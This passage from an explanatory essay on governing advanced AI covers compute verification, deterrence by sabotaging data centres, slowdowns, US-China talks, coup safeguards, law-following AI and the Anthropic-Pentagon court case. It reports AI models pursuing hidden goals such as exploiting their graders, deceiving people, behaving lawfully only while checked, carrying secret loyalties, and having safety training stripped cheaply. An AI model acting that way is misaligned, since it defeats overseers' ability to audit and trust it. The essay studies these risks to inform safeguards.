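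Reruns also never match the original exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. Despite these differences, Adam Karvonen and colleagues report in *DiFR* (2025) that comparing a model's answers with a trusted rerun let them reliably tell, within about 300 tokens, whether someone had secretly substituted a heavily compressed version of the model.

Better training methods are a harder problem. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer four years from now could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with one sixty-fourth of the computing power, well within the limit. A treaty would have to lower its limit repeatedly or restrict research itself, which is far harder to inspect.

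Most of this equipment does not yet exist in a form rival governments could trust. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies still have to be built, and tested against people trying to defeat them. An American chip with a hidden monitor would look to China like a spying device, and possibly a way to switch off its data centres, so both countries would have to be able to take the monitors apart.

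METR's 2026 study of Anthropic is the closest thing to a trial of an international AI inspection. Even though Anthropic cooperated, much of the evidence was ambiguous and most of the best evidence stayed secret. Chinese inspectors in California, or American inspectors in Hangzhou, would face much more secrecy. They could probably verify compliance with a simple rule, such as a ban on very large training runs, more easily than they could judge how much AI was speeding up research.

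### Threatening a rival's data centres

Governments that cannot agree on inspections might still restrain each other with threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

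*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. According to the paper, this situation largely exists already. A government could start by spying and then secretly spoil training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the power stations or cooling systems that data centres depend on, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres themselves. The paper advises governments to explain these steps to each other in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

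The idea depends on sabotage working, and the nuclear record gives only limited support for that. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded with a much larger secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Neither country gave up its programme because of the attack, though each lost some time. An AI developer could recover sooner if it had copies of its models elsewhere.

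Critics have also doubted that governments would recognise when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies could miss a breakthrough in methods that required no new construction, or see a threat where none existed. A missile launch is a single visible event, whereas AI took over more of the research at Anthropic gradually, and even one of the founders could not say exactly how much it was helping. A rival's intelligence agency would have to decide when such a gradual change had become a bid for dominance.

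Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that Cold War deterrence also worked without perfectly clear red lines. That is true, but under nuclear deterrence a government holds back unless it is attacked, while under MAIM it must attack first because of what it expects a rival to become. Small errors would matter much more as a result. Suppose each of two governments has a 5% chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other has crossed the line. Over ten years, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

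If the United States or China bombed the other's data centres, the attack could lead to nuclear war, which makes the threat of bombing hard to believe. Secret sabotage is easier to believe, but the victim may not be able to tell it from an accident, and a government that suspects sabotage may retaliate anyway. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could therefore cause the war it is meant to prevent. It is probably better as a prediction of how frightened governments would behave than as a plan for living safely with AI. Inspections would make it less dangerous, because governments with reliable information would have less reason to act on a guess.

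### Building capacity together

Countries that trail the leaders can protect themselves from domination by depending on them less. Harari proposes that smaller states build AI capacity together, since few could afford it alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Yoshua Bengio and researchers at several universities and institutes, similarly proposes that states pool computing infrastructure, data and talent, according to the Paris Peace Forum (2025).

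European countries have pooled their efforts before, to build aircraft. France and West Germany launched Airbus in 1970 because no European manufacturer could compete with the American ones by itself. Airbus succeeded, but it did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. A country that had to wait 33 years for a good AI model would by then depend on one built elsewhere.

By Epoch AI's figures, all the countries outside the two leaders could together pool only about a quarter as much computing power as the United States has, and American cloud companies own much of that. But shared data centres running good open-weight models would let members keep their tax offices and hospitals working if a foreign supplier cut them off. This would cost much less than trying to produce the best model in the world, and it would address the kind of dependence that led to Egypt's loss of independence.

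High-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six, a UN envoy said, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). At that summit, in Barbados in November, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries basic computing power, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. The UN also supports a network of 27 AI training and research centres, and its secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed a fund to build capacity, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

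Another possible protection is a "kill switch" for foreign AI models. Asked whether her government should have one, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said the ability to cut the models off had to be a condition of the sale (allAfrica, 2026). This would help if a model malfunctioned, but much less if a supplier raised its prices, because the country would lose the service its offices relied on.

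### Sharing the gains

A leading country could also share its income from AI, which would give others less reason to fear its lead. The usual precedent is the Marshall Plan, under which the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952. The aid was mostly grants and came to roughly 1% of American output a year. The United States asked the recipients to plan their recovery together, which helped bring France and West Germany into the same institutions.

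The Marshall Plan was generous, but America also wanted customers for its exports and feared that poor Europeans would vote for communists. A country that led in AI might have neither motive if it could sell its output at home and had no serious rival. The offer also divided Europe, because the Soviet Union refused it in 1947 and made its eastern European allies refuse too.

The United States gave Europe money through the Marshall Plan but did not share the atomic bomb. In 1946 Congress had stopped nuclear cooperation even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. A few years later America began to share civilian nuclear technology, some of which India used for its 1974 nuclear test. India made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, with heavy water from the United States. The Marshall Plan is therefore a precedent for sharing AI's profits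 or giving access to finished services, but a poor one for handing over the most powerful models.

An AI version of the Marshall Plan would not have to be very expensive for the giver. One per cent of American output is now about $300 billion a year, more than the $212 billion or so that rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. The harder problem is that the leading country could stop paying. Congress had to approve Marshall aid every year, and a future Congress could cancel an AI fund when it was no longer useful. Giving other countries shares in AI companies, or building data centres on their territory, would be harder to reverse than an annual payment, though a government with a large enough lead could still ignore their property rights.

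### Slowing down

The most direct response to having too little time is to develop AI more slowly. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. He said the company would use the time to work on security and on alignment, which means making AI do what its developers intend. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable.

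The AI Futures Project estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and so does training at other companies. The announcement may have more effect as an example for others to follow, or as a way to learn what a company gives up by pausing.

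Leading figures with links to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown in AI development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that President Trump has asked American companies not to slow down, so that they stay ahead of China.

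China's progress limits how long America could pause AI development alone. If leading Chinese models are four to seven months behind, a six-week pause by every American company could use up between a fifth and a third of the lead. The loss might be smaller, since Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models and would have fewer new ones to study.

A coordinated slowdown would need at least four things:

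1. **An agreed limit.** Governments could limit the size of training runs, the use of AI in AI research, or both. A limit on training alone would let companies continue to improve their methods.
2. **Every leading developer.** That means the main American and Chinese companies, any secret government projects, and the makers of open-weight models. American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back products, so the companies would need legal protection.
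3. **Verification.** Without it, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.
4. **A plan for the end.** If factories kept making chips during a year's pause, companies could restart with far more computing power and make up much of the lost time. Governments would have to limit chips too, or agree what safety work had to succeed before anyone resumed.

Rival powers have occasionally agreed to limit their weapons. At Washington in 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to limit the size of their fleets. The United States accepted a fleet equal to Britain's, although it could have outbuilt everyone. The treaty worked partly because battleships are hard to hide. Navies built more cruisers instead, and Japan, which had to accept a smaller fleet than Britain and the United States, announced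 in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Still, the treaty gave the powers more than a decade without a battleship race.

The pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 had no treaty or inspectors. It ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed with a long series of tests it had prepared in secret. Two years later, the governments that had paused signed a lasting ban on tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, where other countries could detect them from a distance. An AI slowdown would probably have to start with what outsiders can already see, such as the construction of huge data centres.

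### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Diplomacy in 2026 has produced many promises but no limits. French President Emmanuel Macron gathered governments and AI companies on 9 November to issue the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Under the Call, as described in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promise to report publicly what their best models can do and their known risks, to help qualified outside experts test the models, and to have ways of shutting them down. Signers will publish non-sensitive test results in a common format and warn one another about serious incidents. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

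OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call at the start. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, although the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting. By 23 November, Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as supporters, but the countries with most of the world's computing power had still not joined.

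The Call is also voluntary. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it has no means of enforcement. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, agreed with its contents but said it would never work without regulators. Macron has since argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before selling in a country. Europe is a large enough market for this requirement to matter to Google and Meta, but it would have less effect on an army or a company's internal research.

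A separate appeal by Norway and Finland for human control of the most advanced AI has attracted more governments. Leaders of more than 20 countries supported it in September, but France had not signed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had backed it.

When Guterres opened a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July, he used language close to Harari's, saying that "an experiment is being run on our own societies" without a plan or consent (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*). At the Barbados summit on 23 November, he called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent oversight of advanced models.

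The framework falls far short of a nuclear-style inspectorate. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said it was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions. The organisers left military uses of AI out of the planned discussions, although Guterres used the summit to repeat his support for a ban on autonomous weapons, as allAfrica reports. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline. The United States may well refuse. In Shenzhen a few days before the summit, Trump rejected any global regulation that could restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

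### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made more progress by talking directly, mostly about accidents and misunderstandings. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a channel for AI-related incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

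After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). An officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target would satisfy that wording. China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance or which operations count as major.

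The rivalry over chips has continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China threatened countermeasures. According to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the summit produced warm words but no major breakthrough. The US restrictions may protect America's lead, but they make an inspection treaty harder to negotiate because they give China a reason to hide the chips it has smuggled in and to build factories that no foreign register covers.

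Military contacts have also grown. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss dangerous encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A memorandum on preventing accidents is still unfinished. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said America wants neither to strangle China nor to change its regime, though it insists on a favourable balance of power in the region. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

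A crisis line can help even governments that distrust each other. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy, and the two countries set up a direct line the next year. But in February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the US defence secretary. That is why Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, stress that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who already know each other are more likely to answer the phone, and can better judge whether the caller is telling the truth about a runaway AI system or covering up an attack.

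## Safeguards within states

Agreements between states do little for people whose own government uses AI against them, or whose government loses power to a company that controls the AI. Their protection has to come from inside the country. It requires limiting whoever commands the AI and ensuring that everyone else remains too important to ignore.

### Making a coup harder

*AI-Enabled Coups* explains how a small group could seize power by replacing soldiers and officials with obedient AI. To guard against this, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several outside parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

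Researchers have tried audits of this kind on a small scale. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the programs that graded its answers, then asked four teams to identify the goal. The three teams with access to the model's internal files and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Auditors therefore need much more access than a customer gets, but a plotter who controlled the company could doctor the training data before the auditors arrived.

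Sharing access means giving people who might resist a coup the same tools as those who might attempt one. If a president's staff had sole access to the best model, they could out-plan Congress and the courts. Lawyers in Congress would have a better chance of noticing an attempted coup if they had the same model. They could use it through an ordinary account, so the developer wouldn't have to hand over the model itself.

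An army that buys AI from several suppliers is more likely to get some disloyal systems, but less likely to have most of its systems be disloyal. Suppose each supplier's model has a 10% chance of containing a secret loyalty. An army with one supplier faces a 10% chance that all its AI answers to somebody else. If it splits its purchases equally among three suppliers, the chance that at least one model is disloyal rises to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, but the chance that two or more are disloyal falls to about 3%. The trade-off is worthwhile if a coup needs most of the army. But if all three suppliers had built their models with help from the same earlier model, one secret loyalty could have spread to all of them.

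Armies and police forces also need rules about what their AI may do, because copies of a model are less likely than soldiers to disobey individually. Soldiers each decide whether to obey, and they watch what the others do. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. A military court sent him to prison, and other officers led the army in. Thousands of copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey, depending on how the model had been trained months before. A law could forbid any one person from changing a military model's instructions alone. It could also require the army to record the orders it gives the model and let inspectors outside the chain of command read them.

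### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law. The paper defines these agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. It uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents loyal to their users but indifferent to the law, which would make them ideal accomplices. The researchers want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, as it does on people, without giving the agents a person's rights.

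An earlier post, *Law-Following AI 1*, gives a strict version of the standard. An AI should interpret laws as a lawyer would, assume they apply to it as they would to a human, and obey them whether or not its user wants it to. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before a government gives AI agents any of its power, it should verify that they would obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

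Training AI to follow the law has an advantage over training it to follow a company's own ethics, since voters can change the law but not a company's values. But it is hard to do reliably. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks that existing law could impose duties on AI agents without treating them as legal persons. She is more doubtful about the engineering, because models have deceived people and ignored prohibitions in tests. An agent might obey the law while it expects someone to check, then break it afterwards.

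The law can also authorise abuses. Hitler governed under an act of parliament, and his officials stripped Jews of their citizenship by statute. Even in a democracy, governments often choose the lawyers who interpret the law for them. In 2002 the US Justice Department advised the CIA that waterboarding was not torture. An AI agent that deferred to this advice would have gone along with waterboarding. But an agent that interpreted the law for itself would give a great deal of power to whoever had trained its legal judgement.

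Law-following AI would therefore work best against a crude power grab, such as an order to arrest the opposition or ignore an election result. It is still mostly a research programme, and the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) call it only "plausibly desirable".

### What developers tell their models about power

Anthropic has written the more detailed rules about illegitimate power in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it published in January and uses to train Claude. Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, finds this striking because Anthropic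 encourages refusal rather than just permitting it. Anthropic tells Claude to judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether people gained the power fairly, whether courts and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, addresses the subject mainly by banning certain uses. Its firmest rules prohibit using the models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found these rules unchanged. OpenAI also added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). The company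 admits that its current models don't fully follow the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Neither set of rules would do much to stop a developer determined to break it. Under the Model Spec, as Infobae describes it, OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, companies that build on its models work within them, and users work within the limits set by both. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a comment on an earlier version, Mowshowitz warned that whoever controlled the top level could direct the system toward any objective. Anthropic's rules have a similar gap. Claude may refuse to help with a power grab, but Anthropic also asks it not to resist retraining, so a faction inside the company could train a version that didn't refuse.

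Removing a model's safety training would not take long. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of it from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. The models most useful for a coup, such as those a company builds for an army or keeps for its own research, may also have different rules. Anthropic, for example, says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

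Published rules for how an AI model behaves make a conspiracy riskier, because employees, auditors and customers can compare the model's behaviour with what the company promised. A plotter who trained a secret version would need help from engineers who knew it broke the rules, and any of them might report it. This protection depends on whether the rules also cover internal models and whether outsiders can test those models.

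### Anthropic and the US defence department

In 2026 a government tried to remove a developer's limits. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts, and the later dates come from court records.

- **Autumn 2025:** The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asks Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic drops most of its restrictions but keeps two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.
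- **9 January 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he will label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.
- **27 February:** President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth bars defence contractors from doing any business with the company.
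- **3 March:** Hegseth makes the formal designation.
- **27 August:** A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic.
- **25 September:** An appeals court in Washington rules for the department under a different law.

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the label didn't fit, because the law she was applying concerns sabotage by an adversary. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before he called it a danger. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

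The Washington case, D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), depended on a 2018 law about the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Two of the three judges held that training restrictions into Claude could count as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but said the law concerned Anthropic's actions, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

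Judge Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude. The majority on the Washington court, however, worried that Anthropic could train its limits into the model, so that a defence system might "fail to engage". A purely contractual limit offers little protection against a customer plotting a coup, because it depends on the customer's honesty. Training the limit into the model removes that dependence, but after the Washington ruling, the department can treat such a limit as a reason to exclude the supplier.

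The government also has a reasonable argument, because a company that could disable an army's AI during a war would have a frightening amount of power. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. Limits that Congress wrote into law would restrain both generals and executives. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit where the law is out of date. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could turn such records into files on millions of people. Anthropic's chief executive argued during the negotiations that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible.

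The case is still open, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A week later, 17 former national security officials warned the court that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse the rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, since the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

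Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude, and was due to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). OpenAI says its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons (*Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). How firmly these limits bind the department depends on the contracts' wording. As with General Xu, a refusal achieves little if someone else is willing to do the job.

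### What European law can stop

The European Union has gone further than the United States in putting limits into law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have the strictest duties, and must assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

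These powers are better suited to restraining a careless company than one seeking power. The code of practice that most leading developers follow lists four risks to examine (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation), but a coup isn't among them. A developer that kept its best model for internal use might also escape the rules, because they mostly apply once a company puts a model on the market.

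The Act also limits surveillance. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need approval from a judge or independent authority. The rules are looser for identifying people later from recordings.

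In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it possible to ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Lawyers argued that the law broke the AI Act, but no one blocked it before the Budapest march that June. More than 100,000 people marched anyway. A ban on surveillance is weakest when a government's own police want to break it. The AI Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, the systems a coup would depend on.

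### Poor relief and unrest

Legal limits are easier to defend in a country where few people are desperate. The study of German austerity found that spending cuts helped the Nazis. England followed the opposite policy for longer. From 1601 every parish had to tax property to support its poor. Around 1800 this cost about 2% of national income, and in 1803 about one person in nine received help.

The economists Avner Greif and Murat Iyigun argued in 2013 that poor relief made industrialisation more peaceful. A worker who could count on a minimum income had less reason to riot when a machine replaced him, so inventors met less resistance. Using records from English counties between 1650 and 1830, Greif and Iyigun found that counties that spent more on the poor had less unrest and more innovation.

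Parishes didn't set their spending at random, so the result is hard to interpret. A well-run county could have had both generous relief and fewer riots. But frightened parishes often raised relief after a riot, which would hide some of its calming effect. Relief didn't prevent all unrest. The Captain Swing riots were worst in the south and east, where many farm labourers depended on it. At Brede in Sussex, labourers hauled the official who ran poor relief out of the parish in a cart. Similar evidence that relief reduces unrest comes from modern India, where Thiemo Fetzer found that a rural job guarantee weakened the link between poor monsoons and Maoist violence.

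The English system may have kept the peace, but its end is a warning that relief doesn't give the poor the power to stop others from restricting it. The Reform Act of 1832 gave more influence to the property owners who paid for relief, and two years later Parliament passed a new Poor Law, which aimed to make able-bodied people enter a workhouse to get help.

### Sharing income and ownership

Proposals to share the gains from AI differ mostly in who could later take the money away. The amounts are large but not impossible. Paying every American $12,000 a year would cost about $4 trillion, nearly 14% of current US output. If AI doubled output, the same payments would cost about 7%.

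| Proposal | What people receive | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A regular payment from taxes | Any government with a majority |
| Public fund | A yearly dividend from shares the state owns | The government that runs the fund |
| Windfall clause | Part of a company's profits, if they become enormous | The company, unless a court enforces the promise |
| Personal shares | Dividends, and votes in AI companies | The owner, by selling, or a state that seizes them |
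| Personal or local computing power | AI that people run on their own machines | Whoever controls the chips and electricity |

A government can easily reduce a dividend, as Alaska's did in 2016. The state has paid residents a yearly share of its oil fund's earnings since 1982, but that year the governor vetoed about half of the money, which cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend had to go through the ordinary budget. Alaskans can still vote out a governor who cuts their dividend.

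Personal shares look safer, but people may not keep them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Prices rose about 25-fold that year, many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen owned much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, but millions of scattered shareholders seldom control a company, because most don't vote.

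Basic income and public funds would protect people from poverty but leave them dependent on the state, while a windfall clause would make them dependent on a company's promise. Voting shares that can't be sold would restore some leverage, particularly if shareholders could elect a trustee with the power to remove a company's directors. Local computing power would give people a little independence from any single supplier. None of the measures in the table replaces the power to strike, because a ruler loses nothing when people stop receiving a dividend. Income sharing is therefore safest where people's votes already count.

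### Central control or wide access

Most of these safeguards aim to stop a few people from controlling AI. But safeguards against terrorists and criminals often require concentrating control, because the easiest way to stop a dangerous model from spreading is to let very few people have it.

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one could be a black ball, an invention that destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear bombs need rare materials and a large industry. If anyone could have made one at home by heating sand in a microwave oven, Bostrom argues, cities could not have survived. He concludes that a world with such an invention would need policing good enough to stop almost any individual from using it, and governments able to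 act together. In one version of this policing, everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Bostrom recognises that a tyrant could use the same system, and offers it as an illustration of what safety might require.

In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears that a central body strong enough to stop every misuse of technology would sooner or later misuse its own power. He wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves without a central authority, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software that engineers can prove secure. He compares this to Switzerland, whose mountains made it easier to defend and helped its communities govern themselves.

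A simple calculation shows why neither position is clearly right. If a million people have access to a catastrophic weapon and each has a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year, there is about a 10% chance each year that somebody will. If a single authority controls it and has a 1% chance each year of turning tyrannical, there is about a 39% chance that it will do so within 50 years. Nobody knows the real numbers, and small changes in them reverse the comparison. The harms also differ, because a society might recover from a terrible attack, but a tyranny with advanced AI might never end.

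Bostrom's argument is strongest for weapons that have no good defence, and Buterin's for threats that defenders can respond to quickly. Programmers can often fix software within days, but the first Covid vaccine took about eleven months to reach the public, and fitting better air filters in most buildings could take decades.

Some of the conflict disappears because millions of people can use a model while its files stay in a guarded data centre. But access alone gives them little independence, since the developer still controls the model and can close their accounts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that power over superintelligence will either stay with a few companies or spread among the people, and that he wants it to spread. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he offers people access to AI but doesn't mention a range of competing suppliers.

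A better design would let many people use the strongest models, give several independent bodies the right to inspect them, and require at least two of those bodies to approve any change to a model's rules. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend similar shared access. The design could still fail if the president appointed all the inspectors.

In 2025, Buterin suggested another way to combine the two aims, as a last resort. Large AI chips would need a new permission code every week, signed by three international bodies. If any one of them refused, all these chips would stop. The codes would work for every chip or for none, so nobody could use the system to halt only a rival. It would give central bodies the power to stop AI but not to direct it. However, it would not cover chips already in use, including smuggled ones, and a chip maker could secretly build some that needed no code. Any one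 of the three bodies could also cut off hospitals and every other user of the chips.

Tight control of AI models may not last long. The best open models are usually only months behind the closed ones, and nobody can recall a file once thousands of people have copied it. Restricting a new model would then give defenders a few months to prepare, which is enough time to fix a lot of software but not to install new air filters in every school.
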